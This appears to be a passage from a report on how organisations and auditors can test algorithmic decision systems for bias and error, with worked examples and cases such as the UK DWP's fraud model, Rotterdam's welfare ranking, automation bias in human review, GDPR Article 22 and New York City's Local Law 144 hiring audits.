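- It does not let other parties receive or access the data.
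- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI. They must meet the same conditions, and the possible bias must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Including deployers matters for live monitoring because they usually have the final decisions. But this part of the article doesn't require anyone to look for bias, and no part of it requires claimants to answer questions about themselves.

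The deletion rule fits a one-off correction better than continuous monitoring. If the agency deletes its ethnicity data as soon as it has adjusted the model, it can't check whether the adjustment lasts, and Amsterdam's adjustment didn't last. The agency could argue for keeping the data until live results confirm that the bias is corrected, or it could collect new data for each check. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to involve a supplier or an outside expert.

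### The UK's fraud models

DWP's fairness analyses of its Universal Credit advances model show how much a deployer can learn from limited data. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project, a charity, obtained under freedom of information rules. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

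The assessment DWP published in July 2025 gives actual ratios. It covers requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with at most one per claimant. For each group, DWP divided the referral rate and the share of correct referrals (those that staff refused) by the figures for a comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
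| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most extreme ratio is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data, so DWP advises caution. The figures for non-UK nationals are more worrying. If fraud is rare in both groups, honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to be referred.

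DWP calls an outcome "good" if both ratios point in the same direction. The model passes this test for couples because it refers them less often and staff refuse them less often. But honest couples could still be worse off than honest single people. Suppose the model scores 10,000 requests from each group and refers 500 from single people and 415 from couples. If 40% of the referrals of single people are correct, 300 are wrong. By DWP's ratio, only about 10% of the couples' referrals would then be correct, so about 375 would be wrong. The assessment doesn't give the actual precision, so nobody can tell from it whether honest couples were worse off.

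A wrong referral may do little harm if staff then approve the request. DWP found a median delay of one day in those cases, and people it refuses can apply again.

The assessment can't show how many refusals were wrong, and it doesn't give the model's recall. DWP does have staff check a random sample of requests the model scored as low risk, partly to monitor false negatives. The published ratios still give a rough upper limit on recall. Recall equals the share of cases a model flags multiplied by how many times better than chance its flags are. For the benefits agency, that is 5% × 12, or 60%. DWP says its model is 2.9 times better than a random sample. The model can't have referred more than 100% of people aged 66 and over, so the ratio of 49.24 between that group and people aged 35 to 44 means it referred at most about 2% of the younger group. The other age ratios then put its overall referral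 rate below 6%. Its recall therefore can't have been more than about 17%, if DWP's random sample represents all requests and staff judged the sampled requests correctly.

The financial figures are too uncertain to confirm this. Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, says in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and so can't give precise fraud statistics. It estimated advances fraud in 2024-25 at between £0 and £60 million. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, which could be most of the fraud or a tiny part of it.

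In 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test for only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act, which was age. DWP requires at least 70% of people to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of the people its model referred had done so. It says it can't use being in a couple as a proxy for marriage, or reporting an illness as a proxy for disability. It also treats nationality as unprotected, although the Act's definition of race includes it. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". This is a fair criticism of the current data, but DWP could ask a random sample of claimants for the missing information and store the answers separately from their claims.

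In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the watchdog was assured by classified evidence from DWP that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens with protected rights faced no increased risk of disadvantage. Leaving nationality out of the model doesn't establish this, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, so EU citizens might have fared better, but the published figures don't separate them.

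Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the model's retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment". The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July. The ratios above predate the promised retraining, so they can't show whether it helped.

The same questions apply to DWP's newer models. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal analyses also found disparities in several pilot tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. DWP could compare the claims this model chooses with the random sample it already collects for the national statistics, if it counts errors the same way in both.

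### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used machine learning from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' judgements of people, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED analysed it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The journalists had obtained the model itself, whereas DWP keeps its model secret, but they had no live results comparable to DWP's.

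Because the journalists could run the model themselves, they could alter a person's characteristics and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, being a parent or not speaking fluent Dutch could raise the score. This is stronger evidence about the model than DWP's ratios, since a difference in referral rates might come from other differences between the groups.

But a higher score isn't necessarily an error. To calculate false positive rates in live use, the journalists would have needed the right answers for people the model had ranked. To calculate recall, they would have needed them for people nobody had investigated. The training data couldn't supply these answers because it covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after its court of audit warned that the results could be biased. If the city had also investigated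 a random sample of low-ranked recipients and kept the results, it could have checked how many cases the model missed and whether its errors affected some groups more than others.

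## Testing whether human review works

Organisations often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. In the benefits agency example, officials cleared 240 of the 300 wrong flags each month and mistakenly cleared 20 of the 200 right ones. The agency needs both figures to know how much the review helps. Neither appears in its case files, because officials can't record errors they don't notice.

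Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. An official with this bias might see a flag and accept the payroll figure without asking for payslips. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, also warns of the opposite problem. Some people distrust a system even when they know it is more accurate than they are, and may reject outputs they should have accepted. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

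### What the usual indicators show

The simplest indicator is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Suppose software at a permit office drafts 1,000 decisions a month and staff change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. Very different situations could produce that figure:

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts changed | Wrong decisions issued |
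|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive staff | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good software, staff who guess | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

To tell these apart, the office has to know how many drafts were wrong, which requires a sample of cases whose correct answers have been established independently. At the benefits agency, where 300 of 500 flags are wrong, a 2% override rate would mean that officials rejected only 10 flags and confirmed at least 290 wrong ones.

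Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit which found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That is a good reason to investigate whether officers were deferring to the system, but they may have agreed with it because it was usually right.

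Fear of having to justify corrections can also keep the override rate low. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could correct the category, but one recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would "have to explain themselves". According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advisers rarely went against the algorithm. Since they had a reason to avoid corrections, the low number was weak evidence that the categories were right.

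Time per case can reveal reviews that were too short, though a long review isn't necessarily careful. If it takes at least eight minutes to read a claim's documents, official 36 can't have read them all before stopping payment on claim 20417 after four minutes. The agency can also check whether officials have enough time to review cases thoroughly. An official who spends 75 hours a month on 500 flags has an average of nine minutes for each.

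Another indicator is how often two reviewers agree on the same case. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two officials each confirm 90% of flags without reading the files, they will agree on about 82% of cases, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the officials agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A high kappa can also mislead, because if both officials see the score and confirm every flag above 0.70, they will agree perfectly and repeat the model's mistakes.

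The agency could measure what share of wrong flags its officials catch (240 of 300 a month, or 80%) and what share of right flags they keep (180 of 200, or 90%). These figures are more useful than the share of overrides that are right (240 of 260, or 92%), which ignores the 60 wrong flags that officials confirm. An official who overrode one obviously wrong flag a month and confirmed everything else would score 100% on that measure.

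### Inserting cases with known errors

The agency can measure the catch rate directly by inserting test cases with wrong flags and counting how many the officials reject. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping, and the ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists it as an option. In X-ray security screening, software called Threat Image Projection similarly shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells them immediately whether they found each one.

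Suppose the officials catch 45 of 50 inserted errors, or 90%. The 95% range for their true catch rate is about 78% to 97%. At a true rate of 78%, they would catch 45 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at 97% they would catch 45 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. At catch rates in this range, the 300 wrong flags each month would cause roughly 10 to 65 people to wrongly lose their payments. If the agency requires a catch rate of at least 85%, the test hasn't established that the officials meet it. Catching 180 of 200 inserted errors, also 90%, would narrow the range to about 85% to 94%.

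The test also needs cases where the flag is right, because otherwise an official who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

The catch rate also depends on which errors the agency inserts. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look suspiciously high, which a person would quickly recognise as a typo. Suppose 25 of the test cases contain a misplaced comma, and the other 25 contain payroll data that counts each payment twice. Officials might catch every misplaced comma but only 20 of the 25 cases with duplicated payments, a catch rate of 80% with a range of about 59% to 93%. The agency should therefore report results by type of error. It can take realistic errors from successful appeals, but the test won't show how officials would handle an error nobody has thought of.

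If the five missed cases are spread evenly across five officials who each reviewed ten errors, the screen or the training may be at fault. If one official missed all five, that official's catch rate is 50%, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 81%. This justifies rechecking the official's recent decisions, but it is too little evidence for disciplinary action.

Officials should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The agency should also spread the test cases out, for example by adding ten a month for five months. This matters most where errors are normally rare. EDPS points out that attention tends to decline when a system seldom fails. A sudden batch of errors could therefore make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the result.

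A test case also has to withstand a proper investigation. If an official phones the claimant, somebody has to answer, and the employer's records have to match the story. Otherwise, the most careful officials will recognise the fakes. The agency could make test cases from closed cases with well-established answers by changing the names and other identifying details.

The agency should test officials with fictional claims, because if it put an error into a real claim and an official missed it, the claimant could lose their income. Each fictional claim needs a marker, hidden from officials, that blocks payments, letters and debts and keeps the results out of the agency's statistics and the model's training data. Fifty reviews of 20 minutes each take about 17 hours, so the agency should provide extra staff time to avoid delaying real claims.

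Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. An agency could reduce this risk by using reviewers' individual results for training and telling them so in advance.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Inserted errors show how many mistakes officials miss, but not whether the model's output caused them to miss any. To find out, the agency can have officials decide a set of claims before they see the model's scores, then show them the scores and let them change their decisions. Suppose they initially decide 170 of 200 claims correctly. After seeing the scores, they correct 5 of their mistakes but change 20 correct decisions to wrong ones. They finish with 155 correct decisions, so seeing the scores made them less accurate.

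The claims must include some that the model didn't flag. Otherwise, officials who know that the queue contains only flagged claims will know that the model flagged each one before they review it. DWP's queue for advances avoids this problem by including randomly selected requests.

In a blind double review, two officials decide the same case without seeing the score or each other's decision. EDPS contrasts this with a sequential review, where the second official knows the first one's decision and may be influenced by it.

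Suppose each official would miss 20% of the wrong flags, and the agency stops a payment only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 4%, and 12 people a month will wrongly lose their payments instead of 60. If both find the same cases difficult, the number could stay at 60. The rule also lets more incorrect claims through. Each official mistakenly clears 10% of the right flags, so with independent mistakes the agency would miss 38 incorrect claims at this stage instead of 20. Double review also doubles the work, so the agency may want to reserve it for a random sample and the most harmful decisions.

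### What experiments have found

Researchers can test for automation bias by giving people some outputs that the researchers know are wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

Explanations don't always help. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, also cited by EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case summaries. Some summaries included a model's recommendation with various forms of explanation. The clinicians were significantly less accurate when given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The benefits agency's explanation for flagging claim 20417, "Payroll earnings exceed declared earnings", is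 also easy to understand but doesn't indicate that the payroll figure might be wrong.

A larger study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether 1,400 professionals would correct biased recommendations in hiring and lending. Some participants received no recommendations, while others received them from a system designed to reduce bias or from one without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a strong reason to include discriminatory recommendations among the inserted errors, because a reviewer who catches wrong earnings figures may still accept a biased ranking.

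Some measures seem to improve human review. EDPS cites research in which showing people system failures during training reduced automation bias. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance, although other researchers have found that explanations can increase it.

Even when automation bias is reduced, officials using a model may not outperform both the model alone and officials alone. The agency could check this by comparing the model alone, officials alone, and different officials who see the model's output on 300 past claims with known answers. Suppose the model gets 45 claims wrong, the officials alone get 24 wrong, and those who see the model's output get 30 wrong. Human review has then improved on the model, but the officials would do better without the model's output.

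### The conditions for effective review

A poor test result doesn't show why officials missed the errors. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The tests in the table below are suggestions for the benefits agency.

| Condition | How it can fail | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have the means to intervene | A manager sees that an alert names the wrong employee but doesn't know how to correct it | Ask officials to reverse a test flag, and check that the payment would continue |
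| They have the relevant information | The screen shows a score but not the earnings figures behind it | Check whether officials could have found each inserted error from the material they had |
| They have real authority to override | Polish advisers feared having to justify corrections | Survey officials anonymously, and look for managers whose teams almost never override |
| Their intentions fit the role | Targets in Australia's robodebt scheme rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy | Check whether targets or bonuses favour confirming flags |

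The organisation controls most of these conditions, so it shouldn't simply blame the reviewer when an error gets through. The EDPS also argues that human oversight can't make up for a defective system and that relying on such oversight may discourage organisations from testing the software properly.

The EDPS paper calls for standard ways to measure oversight. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and a single rate is unlikely to suit every system. An agency that stops people's income before they can appeal needs a higher catch rate than one that only asks them for another document.

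### When the law depends on the review

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions, such as refusing a social benefit, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

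Adding a person to the process takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person's involvement is meaningful. EU guidelines quoted by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, say an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Tests of human review can therefore serve as legal evidence as well as quality assurance. In August 2025, the authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* urged the Dutch tax administration to plan how it would check its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules.

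The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. According to Rijo, the new rules permit most significant automated decisions if the organisation applies safeguards. Whether those rules apply still depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that most employers it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but its evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make decisions automatically. In its case study, a manager studies the applicants a tool marks green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject.

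An average review time across all applicants could hide this, so the employer should measure review time and overrides separately for each colour. It could also mark 20 strong fictional applications red and count how many of those marks the manager overrides.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. An agency that only supplies a score therefore can't assume that a human decision at the bank keeps the score outside Article 22. If bank staff almost never override the score, that would presumably help show that they draw strongly on it, but the override rate alone can't show why they agree with it.

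Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not a decision is fully automated. Its aim, as quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". A catch rate is better evidence that oversight achieves this than an override rate, because it measures the share of harmful errors that reviewers stop.

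In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaching Article 22. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and those with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while deactivated. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions.

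Uber has appealed. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority on the case, says the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore doesn't settle how thorough a human review must be when a company does conduct one.

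## Audits of systems in use

The benefits agency can run all the tests described so far itself, but then it also chooses what to test and who sees the results. In an audit, someone who does not run the system examines it against stated criteria. The auditor may work in another part of the same organisation, for a firm the organisation pays or for a public authority, or may have no connection with the organisation.

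### Who audits, and what they can see

| Auditor | Who sets the criteria | Usual access | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The organisation's board or managers | Records, staff and its own code, but often not a supplier's | Whether controls work, if outsiders trust the team |
| Paid external auditor | The client, or a law that requires the audit | Whatever the contract allows, often only records | Whether the data supplied meets the criteria |
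| Public audit office or regulator | The office itself, or legislation | Records and staff, sometimes code | Whether the organisation controls the system and follows the rules |
| Outside tester without cooperation | The tester | Outputs only | Whether the system treats chosen test cases differently |

In claim 20417, a payroll file counted each of a shop worker's payments twice. A tester who saw only the model's outputs could learn that it flags people whose payroll earnings exceed their declared earnings, but not that the payroll figure was wrong. The records would show the double counting, and the code would show whether the software checks for duplicates. Only staff could explain whether a manager had told official 36 to trust payroll data.

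Auditors can still use a system's outputs to answer a narrow question well. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the logic of correspondence tests, which change one attribute unrelated to the job and keep every job-relevant attribute the same. If a hiring tool rejects 60 of 200 CVs with one name and 30 of 200 otherwise identical CVs with another, the name is almost certainly the reason for the difference. But when testers send applications to an employer, they can't see whether software or a recruiter rejected an application, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The method is poorly suited to benefits systems because submitting fictional claims could count as fraud.

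*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The audit examined records of about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes, but for mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted at 79% of men's rate. The overall gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have been misleading about the others.

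The records weren't enough to explain these differences. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching method, and the agency kept no record of analysts' search terms, their reasons, or the candidates a search left out. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell treats this as exclusion, which it may well be, but a total absence could also come from a fault in the data. The audit's funding conditions limited it to bias and fairness, so it didn't assess the system's reliability.

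### One audit of the benefits agency

Suppose a public audit office examines a year of the agency's work, which comes to 120,000 decisions, including 2,880 stopped payments.

The office writes down its criteria before it sees any results. It adopts the agency's own limit, that no more than 5% of stopped payments should turn out to have been stopped by mistake. Because an auditor who used only the agency's criteria could never conclude that they were too lax, the office adds two of its own: the agency must be able to reconstruct every decision, and claimants must receive reasons in time to appeal.

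The auditors then pick 200 stopped payments at random, and another 300 cases from all 120,000 decisions. They draw the stopped payments from the payment ledger, which includes any missing from the decision log. They collect the files as soon as they name the cases, so nobody has time to tidy them.

Next, the auditors try to reconstruct each stopped payment from its decision record. They succeed for 188 of the 200. The other 12 files lack the original payroll data. The auditors shouldn't drop these, since badly kept files may also contain the worst decisions.

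To test the human review, experienced officials from outside the agency decide the 188 cases again without seeing the flag or the original decision. They find that 47 payments, or 25%, should not have stopped. Even if all 12 decisions with missing files were right, the error rate in the sample would be 23.5%, and if all were wrong, it would be 29.5%. The office also tests the other mitigations.

| Mitigation | Does it exist? | Does the agency follow it? | Does it work? |
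|---|---|---|---|
| An official reviews each flag | Yes, in a written instruction | Yes, the ledger and log show a review before all 200 stops | No, 25% of the stops were wrong |
| Software holds back claims with no payroll earnings | Yes, the setting is on | Yes, it held all 20 test claims | Only partly, because 14 of the 47 wrong stops came from doubled payments, which it doesn't look for |
| A letter explains the reasons and how to appeal | Yes, there is a template | Mostly, 176 of 200 letters went out on time | Poorly, 19 of 50 claimants interviewed didn't know what evidence to send |

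A useful finding includes the criterion, what the auditors found, the cause and the effect. Here the limit is 5%, and the auditors found 25% in the sample. One cause is that officials have no second source to check payroll figures against. The effect is that about 720 people a year wrongly lose a payment, or roughly 540 to 900 after allowing for chance. The agency can correct factual mistakes in the draft report, but it can't rewrite the conclusions.

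The agency restores the 47 payments and reconsiders every other decision that used a faulty payroll file. A year later the office draws a new sample of 200 stopped payments, because rechecking the old ones would show only that the agency had repaired those. This time 8 (4%) are wrong. The 95% range is about 2% to 8%, so the agency has clearly improved, but the office can't yet say that the agency meets the 5% limit.

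### What a clean sample still allows

Suppose the auditors find no serious error in the 300 cases they drew from all decisions. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the agency could therefore be making serious errors in about 1% of its decisions, or 1,200 out of 120,000 a year.

If a sample contains no serious errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors. The office would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single serious error among the 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or 1,900 decisions a year.

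The benefits agency wrongly stops 60 payments for every 10,000 claims, a rate of 0.6%, so about one in six random samples of 300 claims would contain no wrongly stopped payments. The same auditors found 47 when they looked only at stopped payments. A finding of "no serious errors in 300 cases" therefore means little unless the auditors also state which decisions they sampled from.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every serious error they see. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 2%. The limit applies only to claimants as a whole, since a group that makes up 1% of claimants would contribute only about three cases.

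### New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of government-mandated audits. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, since July 2023 employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

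The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

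The law also leaves much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors largely decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two they found by writing to employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

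The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two firms with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each employer judges for itself whether its use meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others may have had no such tool, or an audit they chose not to post. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

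Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to withhold the audit and risk the fine. In the published reports, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, and several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

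Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with the earlier study, where 9 of 386 ratios were that low, because the reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they're scattered at random, about half of audits that size will contain at least one.

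Missing data is a bigger problem for the ratios. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group. No other group has a higher selection rate, so the published ratio is 1. Another 40 applicants didn't state their race. If all 40 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's rate would be 50 out of 140, and the ratio would be 0.71. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the others, the figure would be 28%.

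Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Auditors can also use test data when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could reveal nothing about the tool.

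### The State Comptroller's audit, and what has changed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, where DCWP had found one.

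Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP therefore checked only companies that had published an audit, and could not have found any that ignored the law completely. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

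DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Its defence that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance is weak, because it had turned down the work most likely to produce such evidence.

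DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. These changes make serious enforcement more likely, but they aren't evidence that employers have published more audits or better ones.

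### How the choice of metric changes the result

An audit can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, Local Law 144 compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of those are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits, also list the metrics among the law's problems.

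Pooling results from different jobs can hide bias in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all of which one vendor, pymetrics, screened through online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which would not raise concern. When the researchers tested positions separately, 17.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, or 10.6% after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on them.

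In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so the relevant figures are those for each job. However, the adverse impact ratio for a position with few applicants is very uncertain. An auditor should report both the average and the separate figures, and decide how to group the jobs before seeing which grouping looks best.

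### Public audit offices

Public audit offices can choose their own criteria and don't depend on fees from the organisations they examine. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is an early example of their work. The government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court developed one in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. Only three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements.

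Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data couldn't independently verify that its outsourced software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The police didn't check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents will occur. These weaknesses in control meant the organisations couldn't have known if the photo software rejected good photographs or the police system was biased, but the findings don't establish that either was the case.

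The court chose algorithms that affected many people or carried a high risk, and it included both simple and complex ones from several fields. That was a sensible use of its time, but readers can't infer from this selection that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Government organisations hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register. The court also examines three algorithms in its yearly audit, according to a letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). At that rate it would need 40 years to examine the 120 systems that were in regular use in 2024.

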